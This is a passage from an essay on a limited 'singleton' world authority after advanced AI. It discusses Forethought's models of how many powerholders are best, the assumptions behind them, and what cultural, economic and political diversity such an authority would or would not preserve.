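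These numbers depend heavily on guesses. Forethought's estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. The models assume that the correct values are linear, so that twice the resources produce twice the value. They also assume that any two powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people. Ten thousand employees of one AI company would be far more alike, so they would count as fewer than 10,000 powerholders. The models don't justify taking power away from everyone except 10,000 people. They leave out fairness, legitimacy and the kind of people who tend to seize power, and Forethought suspects that the best number is higher than the models' results.

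They may even support a minimal singleton with widely shared power beneath it. In the table, eight billion powerholders are worse than 100,000 only if there are destroyers. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, but if someone could, an authority that reliably prevented it would restore the results in the middle column. Deals among millions of people would also need enforcement, which would be a further function.

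But only people with real power count as powerholders. If 193 national rulers divided the universe among themselves, the same assumptions would give an expected value of about 2%, no matter how many cultures they ruled. If the singleton's board decided alone, its members would be the only powerholders.

### What would stay diverse

A singleton limited to a few functions could leave room for taxes as high as Denmark's or as low as Singapore's, for arranged marriages and communes, and for countries to copy whatever worked elsewhere. International trade would not need a world government either, since more than 170 countries already enforce one another's commercial arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty. Leaving commerce out of the singleton's mandate would probably protect local economies better than carefully wording a power over it. In Wickard v. Filburn, the US Supreme Court held that Congress's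 power over interstate commerce extended even to wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm.

An authority that left cultures alone would not necessarily preserve them. Speakers of small languages often stop teaching them to their children because a larger language leads to better jobs, and nearly half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are endangered. Trade and migration could make countries much more alike even if the authority never ordered it.

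There would also be no diversity in the matters the singleton controlled. A country that thought the rules on AI were too strict could not try looser ones. If it thought they were too lax, it could not use force to protect itself from what they allowed in other countries. Most importantly, there would no longer be any governments able to stop the highest authority. Hong Kong, for example, had its own currency and courts, but these did not help its opposition when Beijing decided that dissent was a security matter.
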